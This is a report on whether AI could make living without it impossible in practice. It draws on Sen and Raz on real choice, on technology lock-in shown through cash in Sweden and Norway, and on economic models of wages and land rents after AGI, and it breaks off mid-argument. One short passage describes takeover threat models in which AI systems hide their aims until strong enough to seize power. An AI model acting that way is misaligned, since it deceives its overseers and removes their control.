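# Could AI leave people no real choice to live without it?

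## What it would take to have a real choice

AI systems may come to do most of the work people now do, and much of the teaching, decision-making and companionship too. Some people will not want that for themselves. One worry is that they would still have the legal right to live without AI but be unable to in practice, because they could no longer get the land, income, protection or community they would need.

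A family might want to farm a few hectares, teach its own children and deal only with people, including its vet, the buyer of its lambs and the clerk at the tax office. Even if no law prevents this, the plan could fail in several ways. A data-centre developer could outbid the family for the land when the lease runs out. The buyer could switch to automated farms that sell lamb for less than the family spends on feed. The tax office could close its counter and accept returns only from software. The council could keep home teaching legal but set a standard that children can meet only with an AI tutor. The children could also decide to leave when they grow up and see how everyone else lives.

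Some households already live part of the way towards this. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a critic of the technological society he calls "the Machine", moved to a farm in east Galway, Ireland. According to the New Statesman (2025), he cut hay there with a scythe, and his family still farms. In *Occasionally Asked Questions*, he lists hens, an orchard and a beehive. He also has a website, a page on the newsletter platform Substack and a tip jar for readers, since "children and ducks never seem to stop eating". The household seems to be supported partly by readers he reaches over the internet.

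The family in the example wants an organic way of life, in which most of the work, teaching, decisions, art and companionship come from people rather than AI systems, and people choose not to enhance themselves with technology. Abstainers are people or communities who want to live this way. They can still use machines such as tractors and telephones.

The aim of living without AI combines several wishes that depend on other people to different degrees. A household can refuse AI tools largely by itself, as long as shops, banks and offices will still deal with it. Refusing enhancement, meaning implants, drugs or genetic changes that raise a person's abilities beyond the ordinary human range, is also a personal decision, but the disadvantage it brings depends on how many rivals for the same jobs have chosen enhancement. Living in a society run by people requires voters, officials, judges and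 employers to keep making decisions themselves, so no family can bring it about alone.

*Law and Marriage* (The Catholic Thing, 2010) quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz making a similar point about marriage. He wrote that no individual can practise monogamy alone, since it takes a culture that recognises it and institutions that support it. The parallel is imperfect, because a society in which people do all the governing leaves little room for citizens who would rather hand some of it to machines. The wish for such a society is partly a wish about how others live, so abstainers probably have a weaker claim to it than to their own fields and schoolroom.

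### Formal options and real ones

An option is formal if no rule forbids it, but it is a real choice only if people can take it up and keep it up without undue hardship. *The Capability Approach* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen studied that gap in much of his work. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) distinguishes negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people or the state, from positive freedom, which is what a person can actually do or be. Sen used famines to show that people can have negative freedom without positive freedom. He argued that many major modern famines struck when food was relatively plentiful, sometimes when the supply was at its peak. Landless labourers, pastoralists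 and fishermen went hungry because what they owned or could sell no longer bought enough to eat. This could happen without anyone violating their rights. These famines are the closest precedent for the farming family's predicament.

Not everyone would call this a loss of freedom. The economist Frank Knight thought that a citizen who cannot afford something lacks power, and that calling this a loss of freedom misuses the word. Sen did not mind what the lack was called, as long as it was given the weight it deserves, and he pointed out that Knight himself had called the freedom to act meaningless without the means to act.

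Sen's other example applies more directly to abstainers. Someone who eats very little is fasting if they could have eaten more, and starving if they could not. Sen writes the act of choosing x from a set of options S as x/S. If the set shrinks to T and the person still picks x, they have done x/T, which is a different act even though x is the same. Suppose x is growing one's own food by hand. A family that does this while wages, clinics and AI tutors are available to it is abstaining, but a family that does it because it can get none of them is merely poor.

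The same reasoning applies to people who like AI. Sen remarked that he might freely prefer *The Times* and yet switch to another paper if the government insisted that everyone read *The Times*. Someone who happily uses AI every day is choosing it only as long as they could live without it. So if the organic way of life disappeared, even people who would never have lived it would lose a real choice.

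Raz treated the question of how many options a person needs as one about autonomy, by which he meant being part-author of one's own life. As Penner summarises the theory in *Taking Raz Seriously*, autonomy requires the capacity for it, an adequate number of significant options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. Raz's example of someone without adequate options is a man in a pit with enough food and water to stay alive. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Steven Wall supposes that the man fell in by bad luck, and concludes that this makes him no more in charge of his life. If Wall is right, it makes little difference to the farming family's options whether a government or a land market closes them off.

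A person can have an adequate range of options without having any particular one, which is awkward for abstainers. A student with fifty careers open to her does not lose her autonomy because shepherding has vanished. Wall answers that a person's commitments can make a particular option necessary. If a man has organised his life around a family farm, he can continue that life only if farming remains possible, so farming is what Wall calls a vital option for him. If the market drives family farms out of business, he may no longer have an adequate range, even if he has many other options. By this reasoning, people who already live organically have a stronger case than their grandchildren, who may never form the attachment.

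Wall also does not conclude that society must save the farm. The farmer has an interest in saving it, but an interest becomes a claim only if it is weighty enough to justify duties on other people. A society may decide that cheap food matters more. Wall argues that it should not then reassure itself that the farmer still has all the options he needs to lead his life on his own terms.

### Four conditions

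Four conditions for a real choice follow from these arguments. The list is this report's own working test, not Raz's or Sen's, and others might divide the conditions differently.

Abstainers need land, food, energy and an environment fit to live in. These material means are far from enough for a real choice, since the man in the pit just about has them and still lacks one. A family also cannot secure them all alone, because it cannot grow vegetables in poisoned soil or keep the climate stable. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) went further and argued that Raz's requirement of an adequate range of options justifies environmental conservation in general.

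They also need income or property. This is a separate requirement because, as Sen's work on famines showed, people can be unable to get food even when it is plentiful. A household that feeds itself still has to pay taxes and buy medicine. The amount it needs also depends on the society it lives in. Sen, following Adam Smith, observed that people need more expensive clothes to appear in public without shame in some societies than in others. He concluded that people can lose an ability entirely when their relative income falls. A family whose income stays the same while everyone around it grows rich may no longer be able to do things it used to do.

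A real choice also requires legal toleration and protection. The state must not ban home teaching, unlicensed cheese or a refusal to carry a digital identity, and somebody must stop neighbours or companies from driving the family off. A right of non-interference is worth little if nobody enforces it, and Sen argued that even a person who cares only about negative freedom has reason to want positive action to defend it.

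The remaining condition is that the next generation is able and willing to carry on. To be able, they need teachers, skills and people to marry. Willingness is harder, because Sen's distinction also applies to the children, who are not choosing to stay if they have no way to leave. Wall, for example, presumes that the Old Order Amish, a Christian community that restricts technology, do not give their members an adequate range of options. Abstainers who keep their young by limiting what they can do elsewhere would preserve their way of life by sacrificing their children's choice.

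All four have to hold at once, and the sacrifice involved has to be bearable. "Bearable" is vague, and no formula will make it precise; Raz called the question of how much control over one's life is sufficient "an enormously difficult problem". A rough guide is whether ordinary households, not only rich or exceptionally devout ones, keep making the sacrifice from one generation to the next.

### How AI could undermine them

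Much of the argument depends on how far AI can replace people. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human workers in every kind of task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has noted that definitions vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set a lower bar in its 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI gave AGI less prominence in the principles it published in 2026. The difference between "most" and "every" matters to abstainers because people still have labour to sell as long as some kind of work needs them.

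At the end of 2026, AI has not reached the stricter standard, but it has advanced a great deal, and more than a billion people use it. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Most of this is work at a screen, which is very different from physical work such as mending a fence or delivering a lamb.

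*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and applies the term to economies, states and cultures as well as AI systems. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want, and an institution is aligned if it produces outcomes that people want. Misaligned institutions can therefore contain aligned AI. For example, every firm in a country might own AI that does exactly what the firm asks, and the economy might still stop producing what households need.

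That possibility is the core of gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a company board whose share price plummets when it tries to overrule its AI advisers, because the advisers had the better strategy. Nobody has deceived the directors, but they can no longer make their own decisions without hurting the company. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even basic needs. The latter could happen, for instance, if AI systems outcompete people for land and energy in an economy that looks rich.

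The older fear is a sudden takeover, in which AI systems, or a few people using them, rapidly seize decisive power. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) treats seizure by AI systems as the conventional account of existential catastrophe and the gradual scenarios as a recent alternative. In a common version, the AI systems hide their aims until they are strong enough to act. The practical difference for the farming family is how much warning they would get. Gradual disempowerment would wear away the four conditions at different speeds, perhaps over decades, while a takeover could remove them all at once.

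Both terms describe what happens to humanity as a whole, but abstainers could fare differently. People might keep firm control of AI and vote for a thoroughly automated society that leaves abstainers no way to live without AI. Conversely, 80,000 Hours allows that some kinds of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. The family might then keep its farm, its school and its human friends for as long as it liked, but have no hope of living in a society that people run.

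### Three strengths of the worry

People who say that AI will leave no choice can mean three quite different things.

In the mildest case, a family that lives without AI earns less, waits longer and pays extra for a human accountant, but it manages. Many minority ways of life already come with similar disadvantages, and governments know how to reduce them, by paying subsidies or requiring public offices to keep a staffed counter open.

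A stronger version is that people can abstain from AI only in enclaves, and only with others' permission. They may live comfortably there. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future of human culture with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and connections between tribes are in some ways livelier than ever, though the peoples themselves remain marginal within modern states. But people in an enclave lack security, because whoever grants the permission can withdraw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars think Sen's idea of freedom is closest to the republican one, which holds that a person is unfree while subject to someone else's arbitrary power, even if the person who holds it is kind and never interferes. By that standard, an enclave that depends on permission offers at most a partial choice.

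The strongest version is that living without AI becomes impossible, because at least one of the four conditions fails for practically everyone who wants to do it. This is much harder to establish. Rising costs are good evidence for the mildest version. People often cite them for the strongest too, but a family that owns its land outright, has savings and lives under a friendly government can bear a great deal of expense. Anyone who predicts impossibility has to explain how such families would lose their land, their savings or the government's goodwill.

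## How an optional technology becomes hard to refuse

Lock-in is the process by which an optional technology becomes necessary because other people have adopted it. It can happen without a ban on the older method. Early adopters benefit, for example by saving an hour when they file a tax return from home. Once enough others have followed, offices and firms redesign shared services around the new method, and the old service loses users. Running the old service still costs nearly as much as before, so the cost per user rises until the provider closes it. Its remaining users must then adopt the technology or go without the service.

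Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, described the end of this process in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). He called it a radical monopoly, which leaves people with only one type of product rather than only one brand. Cars have a radical monopoly in a city that has spread out to suit drivers, where people are still allowed to walk but shops and jobs are too far apart to reach on foot. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), Illich estimated that the typical American man spent more than 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it. He travelled 7,500 miles in that time, or less than five miles an hour. The estimate is rough, but if it is nearly right, a technology can become compulsory without making its average user much better off.

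The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that technologies work only if people rearrange their surroundings to suit them, as they did for cars by building roads and filling stations. His essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) discusses the mechanical tomato harvester in California. Each machine cost more than $50,000, a price only large farms could justify. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though nobody had outlawed small tomato farms. Winner also argued that a society has the most freedom to choose when a technology first arrives, before people have invested in it and formed habits around it.

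### A counter that closes

Suppose a tax office has a staffed counter that costs 100,000 a year however many people use it, and each user would pay at most 50 a year to keep it. With 10,000 users, the counter costs 10 each. The office then launches an app and people begin to switch. The cost per user rises to 20 when 5,000 are left and to 50 when 2,000 are left. If one more person switches, the remaining 1,999 would pay at most 99,950 between them, so the counter closes even though they still want it. Everyone who switched made a sensible decision for themselves, but each of them also raised the cost for those who stayed.

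On these figures alone, the office is right to close the counter, since it costs slightly more than its users would pay for it. But the 8,001 people who switched may still like having the counter as a backup when their phone breaks. If each of them valued that at 1 a year, the counter would be worth 107,951 to the town, well above its cost. The office cannot easily collect that money, because few people pay for a service they are not using. How much people would pay also depends on how much money they have, so a poor pensioner who would pay 50 may need the counter more than a rich person who would pay 500.

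A subsidy could keep the counter open, but it is much easier to defend early on, while many people still use the counter. With 1,500 users paying 50 each, the shortfall is 25,000, or about 3 for each of the 8,500 people using the app. With 200 users, it is 90,000, or 450 for each person still using the counter. Abstainers would be among the last to leave, so they are likely to need the subsidy when it looks hardest to justify.

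### Cash in Sweden and Norway

Cash is a good test of this mechanism because it needs its own vans, vaults and machines, which people who pay by card never use. Fifteen years ago, 40% of people in Sweden had paid cash for their most recent purchase in a shop. That share had fallen to 10% by 2023 and 5% by 2025, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. Shops had refused cash from about one in three people who had wanted to pay with it. Almost half of Swedes disliked the decline of cash, although seven in ten said they could manage without it.

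The Riksbank found that one in three small businesses did not accept cash, and about half of those had stopped in the previous five years. The businesses that still took cash estimated that it made up only 7% of customers' payments. Those that had stopped gave security risks as their main reason, followed by the time spent handling cash and the difficulty of depositing the day's takings. The last two reasons fit the example of the counter well, since a shop does this work for a shrinking group of customers. But a shop might refuse cash for fear of robbery even if most of its customers still used it, so lock-in probably explains only part of the decline.

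Sweden's infrastructure for depositing and withdrawing cash has also become less reliable. Deposit machines do not take coins and have limits of around 500 to 1,000 kronor a day, too little for many shops. At times between May and September 2025, up to 30% of the machines run by Bankomat, a company the banks own, were out of service. The banks still met their legal target for access to withdrawals. A county board that monitors payment services thought this was largely because the figures counted ICA supermarkets, which made up about 41% of withdrawal points in December 2025. But the Riksbank pointed out that only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if the shop thinks it has enough in the till. Most bank customers therefore could not use many of the withdrawal points that counted towards the target.

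Norway's experience is more encouraging, as cash has stayed at about 3% of payments in shops since 2020. *Financial infrastructure 2026* (2026), from Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, found that a quarter of people used cash at least once a month. Just over 90% of them also had online banking, payment cards and the payment app Vipps. Few people seem to depend on cash entirely, but 79% thought it important to be able to withdraw and deposit it, whether or not they did so themselves. They resemble the people in the example who use the app but would like the counter to stay. Even so, Norges Bank considers the supply of cash services vulnerable, partly because most of the companies that handle cash have no legal duty to do so.

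Smartphones have not replaced older ways of paying to the same extent. In Sweden in 2025, 91% of people had used the payment app Swish in the past month. The share who paid for their latest shop purchase with a card on their phone had doubled in two years, from 9% to 18%, yet 61% had paid with a plastic debit card. Plastic cards work on the same terminals as phones, so shops do not have to maintain a separate system for customers who prefer plastic.

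People without smartphones have more trouble when an app replaces a machine or a member of staff. *Digitalzwang* (roughly "digital compulsion", 2026), by the German digital-rights group Digitalcourage, complains that customers cannot open parcel lockers run by the delivery company DHL without its app. The group also says that Deutsche Bahn, the national railway, is removing ticket machines from many stations, leaving only counters with limited opening hours. Digitalcourage is campaigning on the issue and naturally picks bad cases, but the concern is widespread. *Wahlfreiheit statt Digitalzwang im Öffentlichen Verkehr*, by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), reports a survey in which 47% of people, and 70% of those aged 60 and over, said they would feel restricted if they could buy tickets only digitally.

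### What the law has reopened

Governments can interrupt lock-in by requiring someone to keep the old service going. In Sweden, making cash legal tender was not enough, because freedom of contract let most businesses choose which payments they took, as the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains. Since 1 July 2026, food shops and chemists have had to accept cash at staffed checkouts, with some exceptions. According to the Swedish parliament's summary, *The possibility to use cash to be improved*, banks must also provide places for people to deposit cash, and businesses must have access to services for change and daily takings. Without these services, shops would have good reason to resent having to accept cash.

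The law is narrower than the government's inquiry recommended. According to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025* (2025), the inquiry also wanted people to be able to pay public charges in cash, including those for health care, passports and driving licences. Parliament has asked the government to look into cash payments for some public services. The duty also applies only at staffed checkouts, so a shop that replaces all its cashiers with machines would seem to be exempt.

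Norway strengthened the right to pay cash in 2024. The rule, quoted in Norges Bank's *The right to pay cash*, covers premises where a business regularly sells goods or services to consumers, and currently applies to purchases of up to 20,000 kroner. An estimated 600,000 Norwegians struggle with digital transactions, according to The Deep Dive's *Norway Bucks Cashless Trend With New Payment Legislation*. The justice minister presented the change as a way to give them the same opportunities as everybody else.

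Sweden also wanted people to have cash in an emergency. In March 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the central bank had advised households to keep 1,000 kronor in cash per adult in case of disruption, crisis or war. The government submitted its cash bill the same month. People who prefer cash have benefited from a fear that the whole country shares. People who abstain from AI may not find such broad support for everything they want to keep, since keeping human music teachers, for example, would do little to prepare a country for a power cut.

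On 8 March 2026, more than 73% of Swiss voters backed a government plan to put the availability of cash into the constitution, and 45.6% supported a similar proposal from a campaign group (Bloomberg, *Swiss Put Cash Into Constitution to Guard Against Its Demise*, 2026). The practical effect looks small, as the government told voters in its booklet that the change would not affect everyday life or bring new tasks or costs (von Wyl, *Cash In The Constitution*, 2026). But the change may make it harder for a later government to let cash disappear.

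Two Swiss cantons have gone beyond payments by adding a right to "digital integrity" to their constitutions, Geneva in June 2023 and Neuchâtel in November 2024, each with over 90% of the vote. It includes a right to an offline life, which guarantees that state services can never become entirely digital, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*. Geneva already had a directive requiring public services to be available both online and offline, so the vote gave an existing policy firmer protection. Critics called the idea more symbolic than useful, and the authorities in Zurich warned that parallel services would be expensive. Zurich voted on 30 November 2025 on an initiative for a right to digital integrity and a counter-proposal from the cantonal parliament, as recorded in Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30.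 November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse* (2025). The initiative sought further rights, including a right not to be judged by a machine.

Germany is still debating whether people should be protected from disadvantage if they don't use digital services. The governing parties' coalition agreement favours "digital only" for administrative services. In May 2026, Digitalcourage gave members of parliament a petition with 70,111 signatures, asking for a constitutional rule that nobody may be put at a disadvantage for not using digital means of access. Such a rule would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers. According to Digitalcourage's *70.111 Unterschriften gegen Digitalzwang überreicht*, Joachim Ebmeyer, a member of parliament for the governing Christian Democrats, replied that digital services should become the norm, with fair and proportionate alternatives where people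 would otherwise really be excluded.

The difference between these two positions matters to abstainers. Ebmeyer mentioned older people, disabled people and those without secure digital access, all of whom may be unable to use an app. Digitalcourage's wording would also protect people who could use the app but do not want to. Public sympathy is mostly with people who cannot use it, and a government could address that concern by offering them help with the app, which would not help abstainers.

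Courts have given some help to people who refuse a technology. In July 2025 a Frankfurt appeal court ruled that Deutsche Bahn could not require an email address or mobile number from people buying its saver tickets, according to BigBrotherAwards' *Digitalzwang der Deutschen Bahn ausgebremst* (2025). The ruling does not create a general right to buy a ticket from a person.

### AI at home and at work

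The polling company Deltapoll questioned 2,055 UK adults in June 2026, and 42% said that they deliberately limited how much AI they used, while 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI if they wanted to. The most common reason for limiting it was concern about privacy, security and compliance, which 29% gave, while 22% preferred to keep working as they already did. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) notes that Generation Z were more likely than Millennials and Boomers to use AI regularly, but also more likely to limit it. Most people who limit AI therefore probably still use it.

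Another survey, reported in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), came closer to asking about abstention. In April 2026, 48% of 2,000 people in the UK agreed that they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, and 22% agreed strongly. Only 26% said they would not use AI in the future, so at least 22% of respondents (48% minus 26%) would rather avoid AI but did not rule out using it.

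Lock-in could explain that gap, but so could ordinary mixed feelings about something useful. The 70% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures only what people expect. Neither survey shows how many people have tried to live without AI and failed.

Employers can take away the option to refuse AI faster than a shop or a tax office can, because a worker who refuses may lose their income. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff that using AI was now a baseline expectation. Shopify would ask about AI use in performance reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work. He wrote that employees were "welcome to try" to opt out of learning to use it, but that he did not expect them to succeed. Later that year Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said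 he had fired engineers who, without a good reason, had not started using AI coding tools within days of being told to.

These are technology companies, and other employers may be less strict. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 64% of UK employers said investors, shareholders or senior leadership were encouraging them to use AI. Encouraging a firm to adopt AI is much weaker than requiring its workers to use it. Of the employers, 92% used AI somewhere in their organisation, but only 46% of workers used it at least a few times a month. So in spring 2026, regular use of AI was not yet a condition of most British jobs.

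A worker who manages to avoid using AI may still be subject to it. Employers can use AI to sort job applications, insurers to set premiums and tax offices to decide whose accounts to inspect. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society who worked on the June survey, argues in *Down with AI doom* (2026) that technology is used on people as well as by them. She quotes a respondent who saw "a vast difference between stopping using AI and stopping being exposed to AI".

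Lock-in can happen faster when an institution uses AI in its own decisions than when an app replaces a counter. The counter loses its users gradually, which leaves time for people to object or for a parliament to act. When an insurer starts to set premiums with AI, all its customers move to the new system on the same day, often without knowing it. Offline-access laws do little about this. A farming family in Neuchâtel can insist on dealing with the canton offline, but that does not by itself stop an official from scanning the family's letter and letting software decide the case. Preventing that would require a right to a human decision, which is closer to the proposed rights to refuse AI.

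### Technologies that stayed optional

Many technologies never become compulsory. Concorde made its last commercial flight in 2003, and passengers went back to slower aircraft. Google Glass, a pair of camera-equipped glasses, failed with the public. Dishwashers succeeded, but a household without one can still wash its plates as easily as before. Printed books have survived e-readers, and in the euro area cash is still the most common way to pay in shops. Popularity alone is therefore not enough to show that AI will become unavoidable, like the car, rather than remain optional, like the dishwasher.

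A technology is more likely to lock people in if the alternative depends on a shared service with high fixed costs. Cash, for example, needs a national network, while washing dishes by hand needs only a sink. Lock-in is also more likely if people who refuse the technology have to deal with people or organisations that have adopted it. A household that prefers letters, for instance, cannot make a tax office answer them. Competition strengthens lock-in further. The tomato growers who could not afford a harvester had to sell against those who could, and herders among the Sámi of northern Europe came under similar pressure when others began to use snowmobiles. Lock-in is hardest to undo when people have dismantled the alternative, for example by building a city in which nothing is within walking distance.

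By these criteria, much private use of AI should stay optional. Someone who plans meals or writes poems without a chatbot does not need anyone's cooperation, and the result is no worse if their neighbours use one. AI is much more likely to become hard to refuse in paid work, because employers and customers compare people who use it with people who do not. The same is true in public offices, schools and clinics, where human staff are a large fixed cost. That cost depends on wages. If the staff in the earlier example cost 200,000 a year instead of 100,000, the counter would need 4,000 users to stay open. If AI pushed wages down, it would need fewer.

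AI could also make it easier to live without a smartphone. It can read a handwritten letter or answer a landline call in ordinary speech, so an office could serve people who struggle with apps without paying for a staffed counter. That would help many older and disabled people. It could also weaken the political case for human staff, which now rests largely on the needs of people who cannot use digital services. If AI met those needs, most of the people still asking for a human clerk would be asking out of preference.

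## Whether people could still afford land, food and energy

A family that refuses AI still needs food, heating and land to live on, and most people pay for these out of wages. In January 2025 Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, argued that AGI could push wages below what a full-time worker needs to stay alive. His main reason was that the number of AI workers can keep growing while the supply of land stays fixed.

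### Wages and rents when AI workers multiply

The argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, L is labour (people and AI systems together), K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, which is fixed in amount, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, each exponent is the share of total income that goes to that input, so if c is 0.1, landowners receive a tenth of output.

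An hour's work earns whatever one more hour would add to output, and a hectare earns whatever one more hectare would add. Differentiating the formula gives both:

Wage = aY/L

Land rent = cY/W

Dividing the wage by the rent gives how much land an hour's work can rent, which is (a/c) × (W/L). Technology and capital cancel out. The more workers there are, human or artificial, the less land an hour of work can rent, however productive the economy becomes.

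Suppose labour receives a fixed 60% of income, capital 30% and land 10%, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000. Output rises about 500-fold (1,000 to the power 0.9). Labour's total income also rises 500-fold, but it is split among 1,000 times as much labour, so the wage halves. Rent per hectare rises 500-fold because the amount of land hasn't changed. If a year's rent on a hectare used to cost 10 days' wages, it would now cost 10,000 days' wages, or about 27 years of work without a day off. If better technology then doubled output, the wage would return to its original level, but rent would double too, so the hectare would still cost 10,000 days' wages a year.

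This is worse for abstainers than for most people. Someone who mainly wants manufactured goods is no poorer once technology has doubled, but a family that wants to farm by hand needs land, the one input that has become a thousand times more expensive. Food falls in between. If land makes up 30% of the cost of growing food, labour 40% and machinery 30%, the original expansion makes food about four times as expensive, and an hour's wage buys an eighth as much of it as before. If technology doubles on farms as well as everywhere else, an hour's wage buys a quarter as much.

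Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives, because AI would also speed up innovation. He expects this to end because innovation has physical limits. Even 1% annual growth for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, additional AI workers would mostly make land and energy scarcer.

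Population growth held wages down in a similar way for thousands of years before industrialisation, because farmland ran short. But wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. AI could remove that floor, because an AI system that needs less energy than a person can keep working at a wage on which a person would starve.

In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds do not come from the formula. They allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to govern or manage.

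### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, that land is fixed, and that firms can swap land for other inputs to a particular degree. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change. Labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold unless otherwise noted.

| What changes | Wage | Land rent | Land an hour's work can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | half | 500 times | 1/1,000 |
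| Technology doubles | unchanged | 1,000 times | 1/1,000 |
| Capital does not grow | 1/16 | 63 times | 1/1,000 |
| Usable land also grows 1,000-fold | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| AI is an imperfect substitute for people | 16 times | 520 times | 1/33 |
| Other inputs can easily replace land | 0.9 times | 29 times | 1/32 |
| Other inputs can hardly replace land | 1/10,000 | 98 times | 1/1,000,000 |

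The third row is close to Barnett's short-run worry. AI workers are software, so their numbers can grow as fast as factories can make computers, whereas doubling the American railway network would take an enormous effort. If AI workers arrive long before the buildings and equipment they need, wages could fall steeply even with plenty of land. AI might help build these faster, which would shorten the slump.

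The fifth row has 1,000 AI workers for each person, but employers cannot simply swap one for the other. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2, which means that if people become 1% more expensive relative to AI, employers reduce the ratio of people to AI by 2%. That is close to common estimates of substitution between workers with and without degrees. People's wages then rise 16-fold instead of falling to starvation levels. Land still becomes much harder to afford, because rents rise faster than wages.

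The last two rows vary how easily firms can do without land, using elasticities of 2 and 0.5, and this matters more than anything else in the table. Wages hardly fall if firms can build upwards, grow food in stacked trays and put computers in deserts, but they almost vanish if firms cannot. No one has observed an economy with a thousand times today's labour, so past data offer little guidance on which elasticity is more realistic.

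With the original formula, wages fall rather slowly. Assuming no technological progress, a wage of 20 times subsistence would fall to subsistence only after labour and capital had grown about ten-trillion-fold. If land's share of income were 2% instead of 10%, a 1,000-fold expansion would lower wages by only 13%, but an hour's work would still rent only a thousandth as much land as before. So the case that abstainers could not earn enough to rent a farm is considerably stronger than the case that workers in general could not earn enough to eat.

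Even that weaker case holds only if AI uses very large amounts of land, or of things that compete with farming for land. If AI companies expanded at sea or in space, as in the fourth row, the pressure on farms would ease, even though families couldn't keep sheep there.

### Other models of wages after AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide jobs into many small tasks and assume machines take over the simpler ones first. In their model, automation raises output but crowds people into fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines pushes wages back up because it makes human labor scarcer relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on whether automation outpaces investment.

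In one simulation, full automation takes 20 years, and wages grow slightly, then collapse before it is complete. In another, it takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. In a third, a burst of automation leaves many difficult tasks for people. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. If automation continues at a slow, steady pace and some tasks always remain for people, wages keep rising.

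That last result no longer holds once the model includes a fixed input such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh gave a fixed input 10% of income, wages peaked after about ten years and labour stopped being scarce after 25, even though people still had tasks that no machine could do. The fixed input makes each extra machine less worthwhile, so investment slows and automation eventually outpaces it. The size of the fall in wages is less certain than its direction, because the model assumes that a worker and a unit of capital are equally productive at any automated task, and a different assumption would change the level of wages.

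Wages can also rise while workers receive a shrinking share of the total. Suppose output is (√K + √L)², where K is capital and L is labour. With one unit of each, output is 4 and labour earns 2. With 100 units of capital and the same labour, output is 121 and labour earns 11. The wage has risen more than fivefold, but labour's share has fallen from half to 9%. If investors can instead choose between tools for people and robots that work alone, and the robots improve much faster, investors will put their money into the robots. People will then have fewer tools and earn lower wages, even where land is plentiful.

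In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages would on average be higher after AGI than before it, but would then stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. He assumes that AGI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power remains valuable. A worker who does a job frees the computing power it would have taken, and the wage settles at or below the value of that computing power. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, while he cites an estimate that all computers together could eventually perform 10⁵⁴.

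His model does not treat land separately, and it lets computing power grow without limit. If landowners kept receiving a tenth of all income, rents would rise with the economy while wages stayed flat. A worker could then earn more than today and still be unable to rent a field. Restrepo and Barnett disagree about whether workers could afford food, but on either account someone seeking land to live without AI has reason to worry.

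Rents might not rise so far. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with a basic resource that people can either consume directly or turn into automated goods. Spending on land is proportional to the amount of the resource not used for automated goods. Suppose there are 100 units of the resource and the proportion is one to one. If automated goods use 60 units, spending on land is 40. If automation makes those goods so cheap that they use only 20 units, spending on land rises to 80. But people might respond to the low prices by buying so much more that automated goods use 80 units, which would reduce spending on land to 20.

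In this model, cheaper goods make land more expensive only if people end up spending less on those goods in total. Even if automated goods cost nothing, land could earn at most 100, which is two and a half times what it earned at first and far below a 500-fold increase. The increase is smaller because Song's basic resource does not grow, and because only consumers bid for land in his model, since AI producers do not use it. His result is a good answer to the claim that automation must raise rents, but it does not address Barnett's fear that AI itself would compete with people for land.

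### Why trade does not guarantee a living wage

A common objection is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties gain from trade if each does what it is relatively best at, even when one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can complete 100 tax returns or draw 20 garden plans in an hour, while a person can complete one return or draw one plan. The AI gives up five returns for every plan it draws. The person gives up only one, and so has a comparative advantage in garden plans despite drawing them 20 times more slowly. If they exchange a plan for three returns, both sides gain. The person gets three returns for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI's owner gets a plan for three returns instead of five.

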